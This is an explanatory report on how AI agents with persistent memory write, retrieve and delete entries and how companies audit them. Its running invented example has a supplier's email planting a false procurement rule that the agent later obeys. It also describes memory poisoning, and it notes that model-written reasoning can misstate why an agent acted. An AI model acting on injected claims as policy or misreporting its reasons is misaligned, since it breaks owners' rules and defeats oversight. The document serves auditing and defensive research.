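# AI agents that remember, plan and adapt: how they work, how they are audited and who is accountable

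## What an adaptive agent is and what an audit must show

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, such as repairing software or ordering supplies. Many agents now keep notes from one task to the next, and these notes affect what they do later. Such an agent can come to behave differently from the system its owner tested and approved. When something goes wrong, somebody has to work out what the agent did, why, and who is accountable for the result.

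### From model to agent

A language model on its own only continues text. It takes a text as input, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probabilities depend on the input and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) calls language models stateless because nothing from one call carries over to the next. If a chatbot seems to recall what a user typed a minute ago, another program has pasted the earlier exchange into the new input.

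Engineers call that other program the harness, meaning all the code around the model that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and manages its memory. The model cannot open a file itself, so it writes a request in a format that the harness recognises, and the harness opens the file and puts the contents into the next input. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists more of what the harness determines, including which tools the model may call, where state is stored, how the agent recovers from a failure and when the work stops. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula agent = model + harness, and counts even the model's settings, such as how much randomness goes into picking each token, as part of the harness.

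The harness has a large effect on results. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites measurements in which coding harnesses around the same model differed by up to a factor of forty in tokens used per solved task. It also cites a comparison in which the ranking of the models changed with the harness. A model's test result is therefore fairly weak evidence about an agent that contains it.

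### Where an agent keeps its state

Since the model retains nothing between calls, anything an agent learns about its task must be kept in a store outside the weights. Shah and Kathrotia of Google identify four such stores.

The working context is the text the model sees at one step: its instructions, tool descriptions, any memories the harness has fetched, and the latest results. Shah and Kathrotia also count the cache that the server builds from this text to avoid repeating calculations. The context has a limited size, so in a long task the harness has to shorten it from time to time, a process called compaction, usually by replacing older material with a summary.

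Session history is the full transcript of one run, which the harness keeps outside the prompt and which can preserve what compaction cut. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a hosted service in which the session is a log of every model call, tool call and result. Entries are added to the log but never removed, and it is stored separately from both the harness and the sealed-off machine where the agent's code runs, so that a user can reconstruct a whole run from it.

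Persistent memory holds records that the agent can read in later tasks. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, by Sumers and colleagues, sorts these records by a scheme from psychology. Episodic memory holds events from the agent's past, semantic memory holds facts about the world, and procedural memory holds ways of doing things, among which the paper counts the model's weights and the agent's own code. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) describes this paper as the standard reference on the subject but criticizes its scheme for naming events and facts separately and then treating them alike. A fact should stand until better evidence replaces it, whereas the memory that a user corrected the agent yesterday should fade unless it becomes a lasting habit. An agent that stores both in the same way can easily mistake one for the other.

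The fourth store is the environment, which includes files, websites, mailboxes and the company's accounting system. Sumers and colleagues propose distinguishing it from memory by who controls it. By this test, Wikipedia is part of the environment because strangers can edit it at any time, while an offline copy that only the agent can write to counts as memory.

The agent can alter two of these stores, the environment and its persistent memory. The harness cuts short the third, the session history, when it rolls a failed run back to an earlier point. Evidence is not safe in any of the three, so Shah and Kathrotia have the harness keep current approvals and the audit log in a separate control store beyond the agent's reach.

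### One turn of the loop

An agent works in a repeating cycle called the decision loop. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails one of its tests. The agent first observes the failure when the harness runs the test and places the error message in the working context. It then searches persistent memory and might retrieve a note from an earlier task that these tests fail whenever a certain database is switched off. Using both texts, the model predicts by writing out a few possible moves (start the database, change the code, ask the user) and the probable result of each. The agent then chooses a move. The model itself, a scoring rule or a vote among several samples may decide, and if no candidate is good enough, the agent goes back and proposes others.

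To act, the agent's model writes a tool call, and the harness runs it after any permission check. The harness records the call, its arguments and its result. The agent then updates its memory, perhaps by correcting the note about the database, and the next turn starts with the action's result.

Real agents skip and merge these steps. Many never compare alternatives, and Sumers and colleagues noted in 2023 that most systems generated a single action and carried it out. Some postpone the update until the task is over. Observations and tool calls pass through the harness, so ordinary code can log them exactly. But prediction and choice happen in text that the model generates, and that text may be inaccurate about what the model read or why it acted. For this reason, Shah and Kathrotia have the harness write every audit record rather than the model.

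The agent loop is older than language models. Soar, a research architecture from the 1980s, matched hand-written rules against a working memory, ranked the possible actions and carried out the best one. It could also store new facts, experiences and rules, but it needed a great many rules in advance. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) replaced the rules with a language model, without changing its weights, and had it alternate between written reasoning, actions and observations. With one or two worked examples in the prompt, the method beat systems trained on thousands of cases by 34 percentage points on a text-based household game and by 10 on a simulated web shop. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes why it worked, tracing the gains to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test tasks, but the loop caught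 on regardless. Persistent memory came to prominence with *Generative Agents*, in which Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) filled a simulated town with 25 characters. Each character kept a written record of its experiences, drew general conclusions from them and added those conclusions to the record, where they shaped its later behaviour. The most common errors were failing to retrieve the relevant memory and embellishing it, and auditors of such systems still see both today. Sumers and colleagues then brought the old architectures and the new agents into one framework.

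### Adaptive, with the model unchanged

For an auditor, an agent is adaptive if changes to its memory, instructions or tools can change its behaviour while the model's weights stay fixed. Sumers and colleagues define learning as any writing to long-term memory, which covers all of these changes. Their definition also includes retraining the weights, which they call costly; adding a sentence to a memory file is cheaper and quicker. One of their examples is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. It writes small programs for tasks such as making a stone sword, saves those that work and uses them to build later programs. They consider this kind of learning much riskier than storing facts or events, because an agent that rewrites its own procedures can introduce bugs or subvert its designers' intentions.

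Developers also change the agent by constantly revising its harness, partly because the workarounds in it stop being needed. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as its context filled, so engineers added context resets to the harness. The article warns that such assumptions about a model's weaknesses become outdated when a better model arrives.

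Changes to the harness can make an agent worse even when the model stays the same. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding harness, with the same model on the same 50 software repair tasks. The share of tasks solved rose and fell without any statistically significant improvement, while later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. Quality fell most often after changes to the code that manages the working context or passes it to the model. The project's automated checks missed every drop that the researchers traced to a specific change, while users complained that the model had got worse.

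These measurements cover success and cost for one harness on one kind of task, and they do not show that an agent became more likely to break a rule. They do show that the model's name is not enough to identify the system that acted. The same researchers found that five coding harnesses had between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. Their example session with Qwen Code includes a notice of an update that had installed automatically.

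### What an audit has to establish

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts with an ordinary mistake. A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The company needs to know what happened, whether the agent complied with policy, and who or what was responsible.

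Nian and colleagues distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and a company reaches it when an auditor can tell whether the agent kept to the rules and, if it broke one, who or what was responsible. Auditability means that the system generates, keeps and makes available enough reliable evidence for the auditor to reach these findings. Nian and colleagues divide it into five conditions, the last of which is that nobody can alter the evidence undetected. Auditing is the process of reconstructing the system's behaviour, checking it against the policy and assigning responsibility. Even skilled auditors may therefore be unable to reach a verdict if the system did not keep the evidence they need.

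Live monitoring serves a different purpose from auditing. A monitor watches the agent while it runs so that an operator can notice trouble and perhaps intervene, and it may need little data to do this. Nian and colleagues give the example of a dashboard that shows prompts and tool names but leaves out approvals, the identity of the caller and the category of data involved. An operator could still find it useful, but an auditor could not tell from it whether a given action was allowed. Monitoring and auditing can share machinery, since a checkpoint that can block a tool call is also a good place to record it, but an audit still needs an explanation for each blocked call and a trace of each permitted one.

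Nian and colleagues' central claim, that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, is nearly true by definition, because they define accountability by what an auditor can determine. The claim still matters in practice, because investigators cannot recover what nobody recorded, so the company has to decide what to keep before it knows what it will be asked. But an auditable system is not necessarily accountable. A perfect record may show which component caused a violation without settling which person or firm must answer for it. That question becomes contentious when a system's conduct has moved beyond what anyone chose or foresaw, a problem philosophers call a responsibility gap. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet carried out a complete audit of this kind on any deployed system.

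### An invented purchase

In an invented example, a company has an agent order its supplies. The company's purchasing rules require two quotations for every order. Before launch, staff give the agent trial orders, see that it asks for a second quotation each time, and approve it. Later the agent reads a supplier's email which claims, among delivery dates and prices, that orders under 10,000 euros need no second quotation. Nobody at the company has made such an exception. Six weeks after reading the email, in a new task, the agent places an order for 8,400 euros with only one quotation.

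The auditor can easily check whether the order broke the rule, given the amount, the quotations on file and any exception that a manager had granted. It is much harder to establish why the agent placed the order. If the email was the cause, its claim must have passed from the environment into the working context, then into persistent memory, and back into the working context six weeks later. Both contexts are gone by the time of the audit. The memory may hold an event ("the supplier wrote that small orders need no second quotation") or, if the agent dropped the source when it made the note, a bare fact that reads like company policy. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes in general terms between what influenced a decision and what justified it, and the auditor has to keep these two questions apart. A false memory can cause an action without justifying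 it, so the note might fully explain the order and still give the company no defence.

Retesting the agent will not settle the matter. The company approved a model, harness version, instructions and tools, with an empty memory. Six weeks after the email, the model may be unchanged, but the memory now holds everything the agent has noted since launch. If the harness changes as fast as the coding harnesses that Ben Sghaier and colleagues measured, it has also gone through between 9 and 108 releases in that time. Unless someone saved a copy of the whole system when the order was placed, the company can test only the agent it approved or the agent it has today. The approved agent will very probably ask for a second quotation, as it did in the trials, but it is not the system that placed the order.

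## How experience is written into memory

Most memory programs have a model read the recent history and write short entries from it, rather than filing the transcript of every task to search later. This step is called consolidation, and it means that an agent's persistent memory is largely text that a model wrote. In the invented example, the purchasing agent writes its note about the supplier's email during this step.

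### One write, step by step

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes how Mem0, an open-source memory program, turns messages into memory entries. When new messages arrive, the program searches its store for entries on related subjects by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program puts the entries it finds into a prompt with the new messages and the ten messages before them, and a model writes new entries from this prompt. The program then computes an embedding for each new entry so that later searches can find it.

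Suppose the purchasing agent has just read the supplier's email. The model might extract three candidates: the supplier delivers within nine days, its paper prices rise in March, and orders under 10,000 euros need no second quotation. The program then compares each candidate with the stored entries on the same subject. If there are none, it adds the candidate. If an old entry gives a delivery time of two weeks, the program can update that entry, or delete it and store the new one. If the March price rise is already stored, the program skips that candidate.

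Adding an entry destroys no evidence. Updating or deleting one removes wording that earlier decisions may have relied on, unless the program keeps a history of its changes, as version 2.2.1 of Mem0 does in a separate database. Skipping new information can also deprive an auditor of evidence. If a manager later confirmed the exception for small orders and the program skipped the confirmation as a duplicate, the entry would still be based only on what the supplier said.

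The model's instructions define what counts as a candidate. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) adapted the instructions of several memory products to a common format, including two sets from Mem0. The "classic" set has the model pick out personal details, preferences and plans. The "additive" set has it keep anything meaningful when in doubt and leave duplicates for the storage program to remove. Graphiti stores facts as a graph of people, things and the relations between them. Its model has to write each fact so that it makes sense without the original conversation, which will not be available at retrieval, and may not add comments on its reasoning or confidence. Letta consolidates memory in the background, merging redundant entries and keeping related ones together. LangMem requires the model to qualify anything uncertain or merely reported.

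Agents also build new memory entries from existing ones. An agent may write a daily summary from messages and a user profile from several summaries. It may also draw general conclusions. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) mentions Reflexion, which saves a written lesson after a failed attempt, ExpeL, which distils experience into rules, and Voyager, a Minecraft agent that saves working programs as skills. Unlike a recorded fact, a lesson or skill generalizes from a few episodes, so it makes sense to test it before use. One variant of the system in *TEPA* runs three trials on a candidate entry: a task it should help with, one where it should do no harm, and one from an unrelated area. The system activates the entry only if at least 60% of the trials go well and the entry has helped with a task it was meant for.

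Such tests check whether something works. Shah and Kathrotia point out that code can pass its tests and still have unauthorized side effects, and that office tasks rarely have tests. If the purchasing agent saved "ask for one quotation on small orders" as a procedure, that procedure would pass a test of whether the goods arrived.

### Keeping everything or rewriting it

The simplest alternative to consolidation is an append-only store, which keeps each item unchanged. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested five designs that range from append-only storage to its opposite. Two keep every turn of a conversation word for word and derive nothing from it. MemoryBank keeps the turns and adds daily summaries, Nemori rewrites stretches of conversation on one topic into narratives, and LightMem works from summaries without the raw text.

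The verbatim store is better for an auditor because it preserves the exact wording and records who said what. It grows without limit, but this has little effect on response time. In a timing test by Zhou and colleagues, scanning an append-only store after a million updates took about four milliseconds per lookup, compared with less than a microsecond for a store indexed by subject. Both times are much shorter than a model takes to answer. A more serious drawback is that the store keeps both old and new versions of a fact, and a search may return either.

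Consolidation tidies this up but loses information. Across all combinations of instructions and models that Zhan and colleagues tested, the model stored only 61.5% of the claims that a user had stated outright and a later task would need.

The products fall between the extremes. Mem0's instructions lean towards accumulating entries, and Letta's towards merging them. A design can also do both. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes Kumiho, which never alters a saved revision and moves a tag to mark the current one. Ordinary searches leave out superseded revisions, but an auditor can still read them. Shah and Kathrotia similarly require the harness to keep the session turns behind a memory entry for as long as the entry exists. Without those turns, the entry's link to its source would be broken.

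### How a claim loses its source

A memory entry can repeat a claim accurately and still mislead an agent about what it is allowed to do. Zhan and colleagues call this authority collapse, which happens when consolidation keeps the claim but drops the facts about its source that limit its use. For example, a calendar program may correctly report that a time slot is free, but that does not establish that the user wants to book it.

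Zhan and colleagues label memory entries by authority. An "authorized" entry can support a user's facts, preferences and decisions. An "attested" entry records what a trusted source asserted but doesn't show what the user wants. The agent may keep an "unendorsed" entry as background but needs the user's approval before basing a protected action on it. In their experiments, the user's statements are authorized, the assistant's are attested, and anything that arrives through a tool is unendorsed.

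The benchmark AuthMem-Bench starts from 50 customer-service conversations about airlines, shops and telecoms, 20 of them synthetic. The researchers built seven pairs of histories for each conversation, 350 pairs in all. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim and lead to the same later task, but in one the user makes the claim, while in the other it comes from a source that cannot authorize the action and the user never adopts it. In one pair, for example, a user asks about a cancellation policy, and either the user adds that their home city is Asterhaven or the policy lookup returns a third-party report saying so. The later task needs a detail that only memory can supply, so the agent should act on the remembered claim in the first history but not in the second.

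The researchers first tested how models write memories. They combined seven sets of instructions (five adapted from Mem0, LangMem, Graphiti and Letta, and two of their own) with seven models, and another model judged the entries without knowing which model had written them. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one claim gained authority that its source did not have, but the average rate was much lower. The models upgraded 17.8% of the claims from sources that could not authorize them, kept 8.2% with their limits intact and did not store the other 74.0%. The exception was GPT-5.5 with Mem0's classic instructions, which stored none of the 350 unauthorized claims. Storing none of them is safe, but an agent that discards everything it did not hear from the user also loses much that it could properly use as background.

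The failure was more common for some kinds of claim than others. The models turned a tool's observation into a user's intention in 2.4% of cases, but turned a procedure from an outside source into a standing rule in 34.2%. When they stored such a procedure, it lost its limits 85.5% of the time. The supplier's claim about second quotations is a procedure of this kind.

Better instructions help, but their effect also depends on how many claims the models store. With one set of the researchers' own instructions, which leaves out provenance, the models stored 419 unauthorized claims and upgraded 401 of them. With LangMem's instructions to qualify reported information, they upgraded fewer than half of the unauthorized claims they stored but stored twice as many, so the number of upgrades barely changed (393). In another experiment, the researchers marked the claim and told the model to store it.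 Upgrades rose from 21.6% to 55.8%, which suggests that the rate had been lower because the models left some claims out. Upgrades fell to 9.9% when the instructions also required the model to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty and whether the user had endorsed the claim. A few added sentences therefore removed over four fifths of the upgrades, so the instructions matter more than Zhan and colleagues imply when they conclude that the main weakness lies in the models. The results do vary a lot by model, from 0.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 29.7% for GPT-5.4 mini under the best instructions.

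The researchers then tested what happens when an agent uses such an entry. They gave each of the seven models a ready-made entry and the later task, and counted a result only if the model called the right tool with exactly the right arguments.

| What the model received | Unauthorized actions | Authorized tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claim without its source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim with its source in the wording | 40.5% | 53.6% |
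| Claim without its source, plus a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Claim without its source, always labelled unendorsed | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Claim without its source, plus the correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Claim with its source in the wording, plus the correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Without the source, the models acted about equally often whether or not they were entitled to, as expected, because the two entries were identical. Stating the source in plain words helped surprisingly little. The general warning and the blanket label made the models act less often in both cases, and only the correct label let them tell the cases apart.

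The last experiment tested the whole process. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the memories and later acted on them. Between those steps, Qwen3.7-Max picked the message that best supported each memory, and ordinary code turned the sender's role into a label stored with that memory. Without labels, the agent took 59 unauthorized actions in 350 cases (16.9%). With labels, it took none. It completed 139 authorized tasks without labels (39.7%) and 140 with them (40.0%).

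The success rate was low because the model had stored the necessary claim in only 256 of the 350 authorized cases, and no label can restore a claim that the model left out. The test is therefore weak evidence about labels in an agent that remembers well. The finding of zero unauthorized actions is also less certain than it looks, because all 350 pairs derive from 50 conversations, and the researchers' confidence interval runs up to 7.1%. They had also used some of the pairs to choose the models. On the 70 pairs they held back, unauthorized actions fell from 10 to zero with labels, and the agent completed 20 authorized tasks with or without labels.

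The experiment also simplified how memory is written and read. The model made a single pass over one conversation, with no earlier entries to update or delete, and the agent later saw everything the model had written. The experiment did not test attacks on the labelling model, although Shah and Kathrotia warn that any model that reads untrusted text to assign labels can itself be a target. A rule that treats all tool output as unendorsed would also give the company's own accounting system the same label as a supplier's email. Zhan and colleagues allow for finer labels but did not test them.

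Trust labels are also hard to preserve when memories are merged. Shah and Kathrotia note that if a summary takes the lowest trust level of its sources, one untrusted message marks the whole summary as untrusted. Zhan and colleagues tried a version of this by giving every entry the most restrictive label found anywhere in its conversation, and the agent completed none of the authorized tasks. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarizing trusted and untrusted material separately or recording the source of each claim.

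### Entries that were once true

Even an entry from a reliable source can go out of date. When a supplier's delivery time changes, an append-only store keeps both the old figure and the new one, and both match a search for "delivery time" equally well. TEPA, which Zhou and colleagues built, reduces each observation to a key, which identifies the subject, and a value. Two observations conflict if they have the same key and incompatible values. TEPA counts the observations that support each entry (*s*) and those that contradict it (*f*), and scores the entry as (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2).

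An entry begins as a hypothesis, and the agent can retrieve it once it is active. TEPA revokes the entry if its score falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if its recent success rate falls below 0.34 once there are at least three outcomes for its key. The second rule matters because the score changes slowly. An entry with three supporting observations would need nine contradictions to fall below 0.3. TEPA moves revoked entries to an archive that an auditor can read but the agent does not search.

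Zhou and colleagues tested this on tasks in which a hidden rule determined which tool would work, and then reversed the rule. During the reversal, an agent with an append-only store succeeded in 21.0% of tasks, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory. TEPA reached 95.0%, and most of its failures came in the first few tasks after the change, before enough contrary evidence had built up. The results were nearly the same when the tools processed real files. A store that overwrites the old value only after a new success also scored 21.0%, because the stale value stayed in place until something else had worked.

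These tests used a fixed program in place of a language model, and the researchers supplied the rules for extracting keys. When they corrupted a fifth of the keys, TEPA's success during the reversal fell to 77.7%. On a separate benchmark with a real model, where corrected facts arrive as plain statements, simple overwriting matched TEPA at 89.0%. When questions required chaining several facts, TEPA scored 4.0% and the append-only store 8.0%. In a test with changing user preferences, the TEPA variant that runs trials did no better overall than an agent without memory. The evidence for revocation is strong for short facts with a clear subject and weak for the free-form notes that agents often write.

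Revoking an entry also requires evidence that contradicts it. An order with a single quotation goes through and the goods arrive, so the purchasing agent would see no evidence against the supplier's claim. A system that counted each delivery as support would raise its confidence in the claim.

### Deleting an entry and what came from it

Revocation preserves old text on purpose, but a user who asks an agent to forget something wants the text deleted. Memory programs are poor at this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, lists forgetting among the stages that systems least often implement. Many systems only lower the weight of old records, which a suitable query can still find. Others delete the record that the user can see but leave the summaries and embeddings computed from it.

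Ameur and colleagues give the example of a user, Alice, who tells her agent a new door code and later asks it to forget the message. By then the agent has written the code into a fact and a daily summary and, a week later, used the summary to write a profile entry. Deleting the message leaves all three records in place. Mem0's delete function also copies the deleted text into a history database, which would help an auditor but preserves what Alice asked the agent to forget.

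Ameur and colleagues tested deletion by planting secrets in ten long conversations and having a seven-billion-parameter model write the memory. After ordinary deletion, an attacker with a full copy of the storage could recover 70 of the 71 secrets. When the system encrypted every item separately and destroyed the deleted message's key, the attacker still recovered 67, because entries derived from the message remained readable.

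Lineage records, which list the material the model used to write each entry, would let a program find those entries. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) defines a deletion as correct only if it also removes everything the model derived from the message, and describes a program that traces the links through a graph. In *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), deletion along such links left nothing to recover, but the test used extracted summaries, and the result does not apply to text that a model composes freely.

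Ameur and colleagues go further with Linera, a system that builds the lineage into the encryption. The key of each derived entry depends on the keys of everything it came from, so destroying one source key makes every entry derived from that source unreadable, including those in old backups. The attacker then recovered none of the secrets.

It is hard to tell which sources a memory entry came from, so Linera counts everything in the model's prompt as a source. A guess, such as the three sources closest in meaning, could miss one from which the model copied a detail. Counting everything is safe but deletes many entries. If users forget a random share *p* of turns, an entry that draws on *f* turns survives with a probability of about (1 − *p*)<sup>*f*</sup>. An entry written from 100 turns has about a 37% chance of surviving when users forget 1% of turns. In the experiments, forgetting 1% of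 turns erased 73.0% of entries when the model worked from whole sessions but 3.8% when it worked from four turns at a time. The shorter windows also gave better answers. The system can rewrite lost entries from the surviving material, which takes another model call for each affected session or window.

The same records would help with the other failures of consolidation. Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to store, at each consolidation, the identifiers and hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the sources, the authority label, whether the entry is still valid, and which entries it replaced. With these records, an auditor could follow the purchasing agent's note back to the supplier's email, and the company could find every other entry that depended on it. Keeping the source turns for this purpose can conflict with a duty to erase them.

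Lineage does not help with deleting facts that the remaining records imply. Zhang and colleagues designed 456 secrets and surrounded each with ordinary messages, such as a booking or a dinner, that together reveal it. They deleted the message that disclosed the secret and everything derived from it, then gave a model the related records that survived. The model still inferred 85–99% of the secrets. The assistants revealed far fewer through their own searches, only 17–29% in one design, so an assistant's failure to answer is weak evidence that its store no longer holds the information. When a model chose ten more turns to delete, 39–76% of the secrets were still recoverable.

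The researchers deliberately made these secrets hard to remove. On average, each can be inferred from about sixteen different minimal combinations of messages. Secrets in real conversations may leave fewer traces. Still, in the two designs that keep conversations word for word and derive nothing from them, the model recovered at least 96% of the secrets after the first deletion. The clues were therefore in the original messages, and better consolidation would not have removed them.

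## How stored memories are chosen for a decision

An entry in persistent memory can affect a decision only if it reaches the working context, and most entries never do. The store soon outgrows the context, so a few entries have to be selected, a step called retrieval. A summary of the whole store is a poor substitute. When Park and colleagues gave a model a summary of all of a simulated café worker's experiences and asked what she was passionate about, it named event projects and a tidy café. When the model was given a few selected memories instead, it answered that she loved making people feel welcome.

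### From a request to ten entries

Suppose a member of staff asks the purchasing agent to reorder printer paper. The harness first needs a query to search the stored memories. It may use the request itself, or the model may write a query. The query can also include filters. In Mem0, for example, a developer can limit a search to one user's entries or to one category, and the program then ignores all other entries, however relevant.

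Next, the program collects candidates. A search by meaning compares the query's embedding with those of the stored entries, so a query about stationery costs can find a note that paper prices rise in March. A keyword search, usually using the BM25 formula, looks for shared words and gives rare words more weight, so it is better at finding a supplier's name or a product code. Each search finds entries the other misses, which is the reason Mane gives in *Hybrid search explained* for running both and merging the results.

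The usual way to merge the two lists of results is reciprocal rank fusion. It ignores the searches' scores, which are on different scales, and uses only each entry's position in each list. In the common version, an entry earns 1/(60 + rank) from each list. An entry that comes first by meaning and fourth by keyword gets 1/61 + 1/64, or 0.0320, slightly less than the 0.0323 for an entry that comes second in both. Because only positions count, the best of a bad set of candidates can score as high as the best of a good one. Graphiti's basic search uses this method. Zep's *Searching the Graph*, a guide from the company that makes Graphiti, also describes an option that favours facts close to a chosen person or thing in the graph. Zep offers another option that balances relevance against variety to reduce repetition in the results.

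Finally, the program cuts the list to fit a limit. By default, the agent memory of the database SurrealDB searches 256 candidates and returns ten entries, and it never returns more than fifty. The harness pastes only the returned entries into the working context, typically word for word (Liu and Ding, *What to Admit and How to Present*, 2026), so the model doesn't see the rest.

### How age changes the selection

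Many later designs started from the scoring rule in *Generative Agents*, where Park and colleagues scored every entry in a character's record:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the agent last retrieved the entry. Importance is a model's rating from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up), made once, when the agent stores the entry. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the entry and the current situation, which measures how close they are in meaning. The program rescales each score so that the lowest value in the store becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then adds the three scores with equal weights and takes as many of the top entries as fit in the context.

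An hourly decay factor of 0.995 reduces recency to about 0.89 after one day, 0.43 after a week and 0.03 after thirty days. Suppose the purchasing agent used this rule, with real hours in place of game hours. It is handling an order for paper, and two notes are candidates for the last place in the context. The supplier's note that small orders need no second quotation has an importance of 0.4 and a relevance of 0.9. A routine note about yesterday's delivery has an importance of 0.2 and a relevance of 0.5. These importance and relevance scores are invented, and the example assumes that the store holds both new and very old entries, so that rescaling hardly changes the recency values.

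| When staff make the request | Supplier's note | Yesterday's delivery note |
|---|---|---|
| One day after the email, hourly decay of 0.995 | 0.89 + 0.4 + 0.9 = 2.19 | 0.89 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.59 |
| Thirty days after the email, hourly decay of 0.995 | 0.03 + 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.33 | 0.89 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.59 |
| Thirty days after the email, half-life of 30 days | 0.50 + 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.80 | 0.98 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.68 |

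The same request therefore brings up the supplier's claim the day after the email but leaves it out a month later. The last row uses a slower decay, c(t) = c(0) × 2^(−t/30) with t in days, which keeps the claim in. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) applies this decay to an agent's confidence in stored facts.

Park and colleagues measure recency from the last retrieval, so retrieving an entry resets its recency. If the agent had used the supplier's note for another order on day 29, the note would score 2.19 on day 30 and rank first again. Two agents with identical entries can therefore retrieve different ones because of what each has looked up before. Because of the rescaling, one new entry with an unusually high value can also lower the scores of the others.

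*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) claims that most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme. Some later scores clearly derive from it. The score in *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of city travel, keeps recency and importance and adds matches on keywords, place and time. But commercial products have moved towards merged searches. Since version 3, Mem0 has combined searches by meaning, by keywords and by shared names of people or things. That version only adds entries, so it has the same trouble with outdated facts as the append-only store. If a score has no term for age, the supplier's claim gets the same score in the sixth week as on the first day.

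### Agents copy what they retrieve

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested how retrieved records affect the work of three agents. One answered clinicians' questions by writing code to search patient records, one predicted a car's path, and one identified attacks from network traffic. Each agent stored past tasks with its own solutions and, for a new task, retrieved one to four of the most similar as examples. The more similar the retrieved tasks were to the new one, the more similar the agent's output was to the stored outputs, a pattern the researchers call experience-following.

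The correlation alone proves little, because similar tasks often have similar answers. A further experiment with the driving agent gives stronger evidence. The researchers compared the agent with a version that retrieved the same examples, but with correct paths in place of the agent's own past predictions. That version did better from the start. When the agent stored everything it did, or everything another model approved, the gap widened over time, as one would expect if copied errors became new examples. When the agent stored only good predictions, the gap closed.

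The storage rule had a large effect on two of the agents. On patient records, an agent that stored every attempt answered 13.0% of questions correctly, one that kept to a fixed set of 100 examples answered 16.9%, and one that stored only correct answers answered 38.9%. For driving, the success rates in the same order were 32.5%, 40.5% and 50.9%. For network attacks, they barely differed (60.0%, 60.3% and 63.3%). The best rule requires knowing the right answer, which the researchers took from the data sets but a working agent can seldom check.

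These agents copied worked solutions, but models also follow bare claims they recall. Liu and Ding used 300 questions in which a remembered claim contradicted evidence supplied with the question. The claim misled DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 91.7% of cases, and in none when the researchers switched the memory off. On another 300 questions, each with a factual answer and a stored user preference that could bias the model's response, its accuracy was 56.2% with memory and 75.3% without. Both sets are designed to provoke this failure, so the rates are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use. Shah and Kathrotia also warn that outsiders can plant entries in an agent's memory, so an agent may copy malicious records as well as mistaken ones.

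### Scoring entries by their results

One remedy is to track how useful each entry has proved and let that affect later retrieval. Brady's system does this for stored cases, using how often the agent has retrieved each one and how the tasks turned out. Xiong and colleagues tested a version that deletes records. Once the agent has retrieved a record more than a set number of times, the program averages the quality of the results the record contributed to and deletes it if the average is too low.

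When the judge had access to the right answers, this deletion rule raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on patient records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When the judge was a language model, the rule lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1% and success at driving from 37.0% to 34.0%. The researchers attributed these drops to the judge, which had too little knowledge of the tasks and sometimes removed good examples.

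Even when the rule works, it makes auditing harder because it removes the records behind bad results, the ones an investigator will want to see. An archive like TEPA's would avoid the problem.

### Rules for admitting an entry

A relevant entry can still be a bad basis for an answer. Liu and Ding give the example of a stored note that a user has held bitcoin since 2013. If the user asks how to buy bitcoin, the note justifies a less basic explanation. If the user asks what to invest in, the note is background, not a reason to recommend bitcoin. The note is irrelevant to a question about writing a CV.

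Both designs apply their admission rules after the search and before the model answers. A single model call receives the query, the recent conversation and all the retrieved entries, and labels each entry. The labels include what kind of statement the entry is, whom it concerns, how well supported it is and whether it is current. Ordinary code then uses the labels to decide which entries to leave out of the prompt, and sorts the rest under headings that state how the model may use them. One design judges whole entries, while the other splits them first, so that "I prefer brand A because its battery lasts longest" becomes a preference and a factual claim, and the code can admit the preference without the claim.

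Liu and Ding compared both designs with pasting in every retrieved entry and with filtering entries by relevance to the query. Another model judged 300 answers for each kind of failure.

| Failure | Every entry | Relevance filter | Whole entries judged | Split entries judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A preference distorts a factual answer | 45.2% | 45.5% | 23.7% | 20.4% |
| The model applies a preference outside its scope | 33.3% | 22.7% | 27.0% | 25.3% |
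| A remembered claim overrides the evidence | 91.7% | 85.7% | 85.0% | 84.0% |
| The model ignores a preference it should apply | 14.7% | 22.7% | 22.3% | 20.0% |
| All four together | 46.2% | 44.1% | 39.5% | 37.4% |

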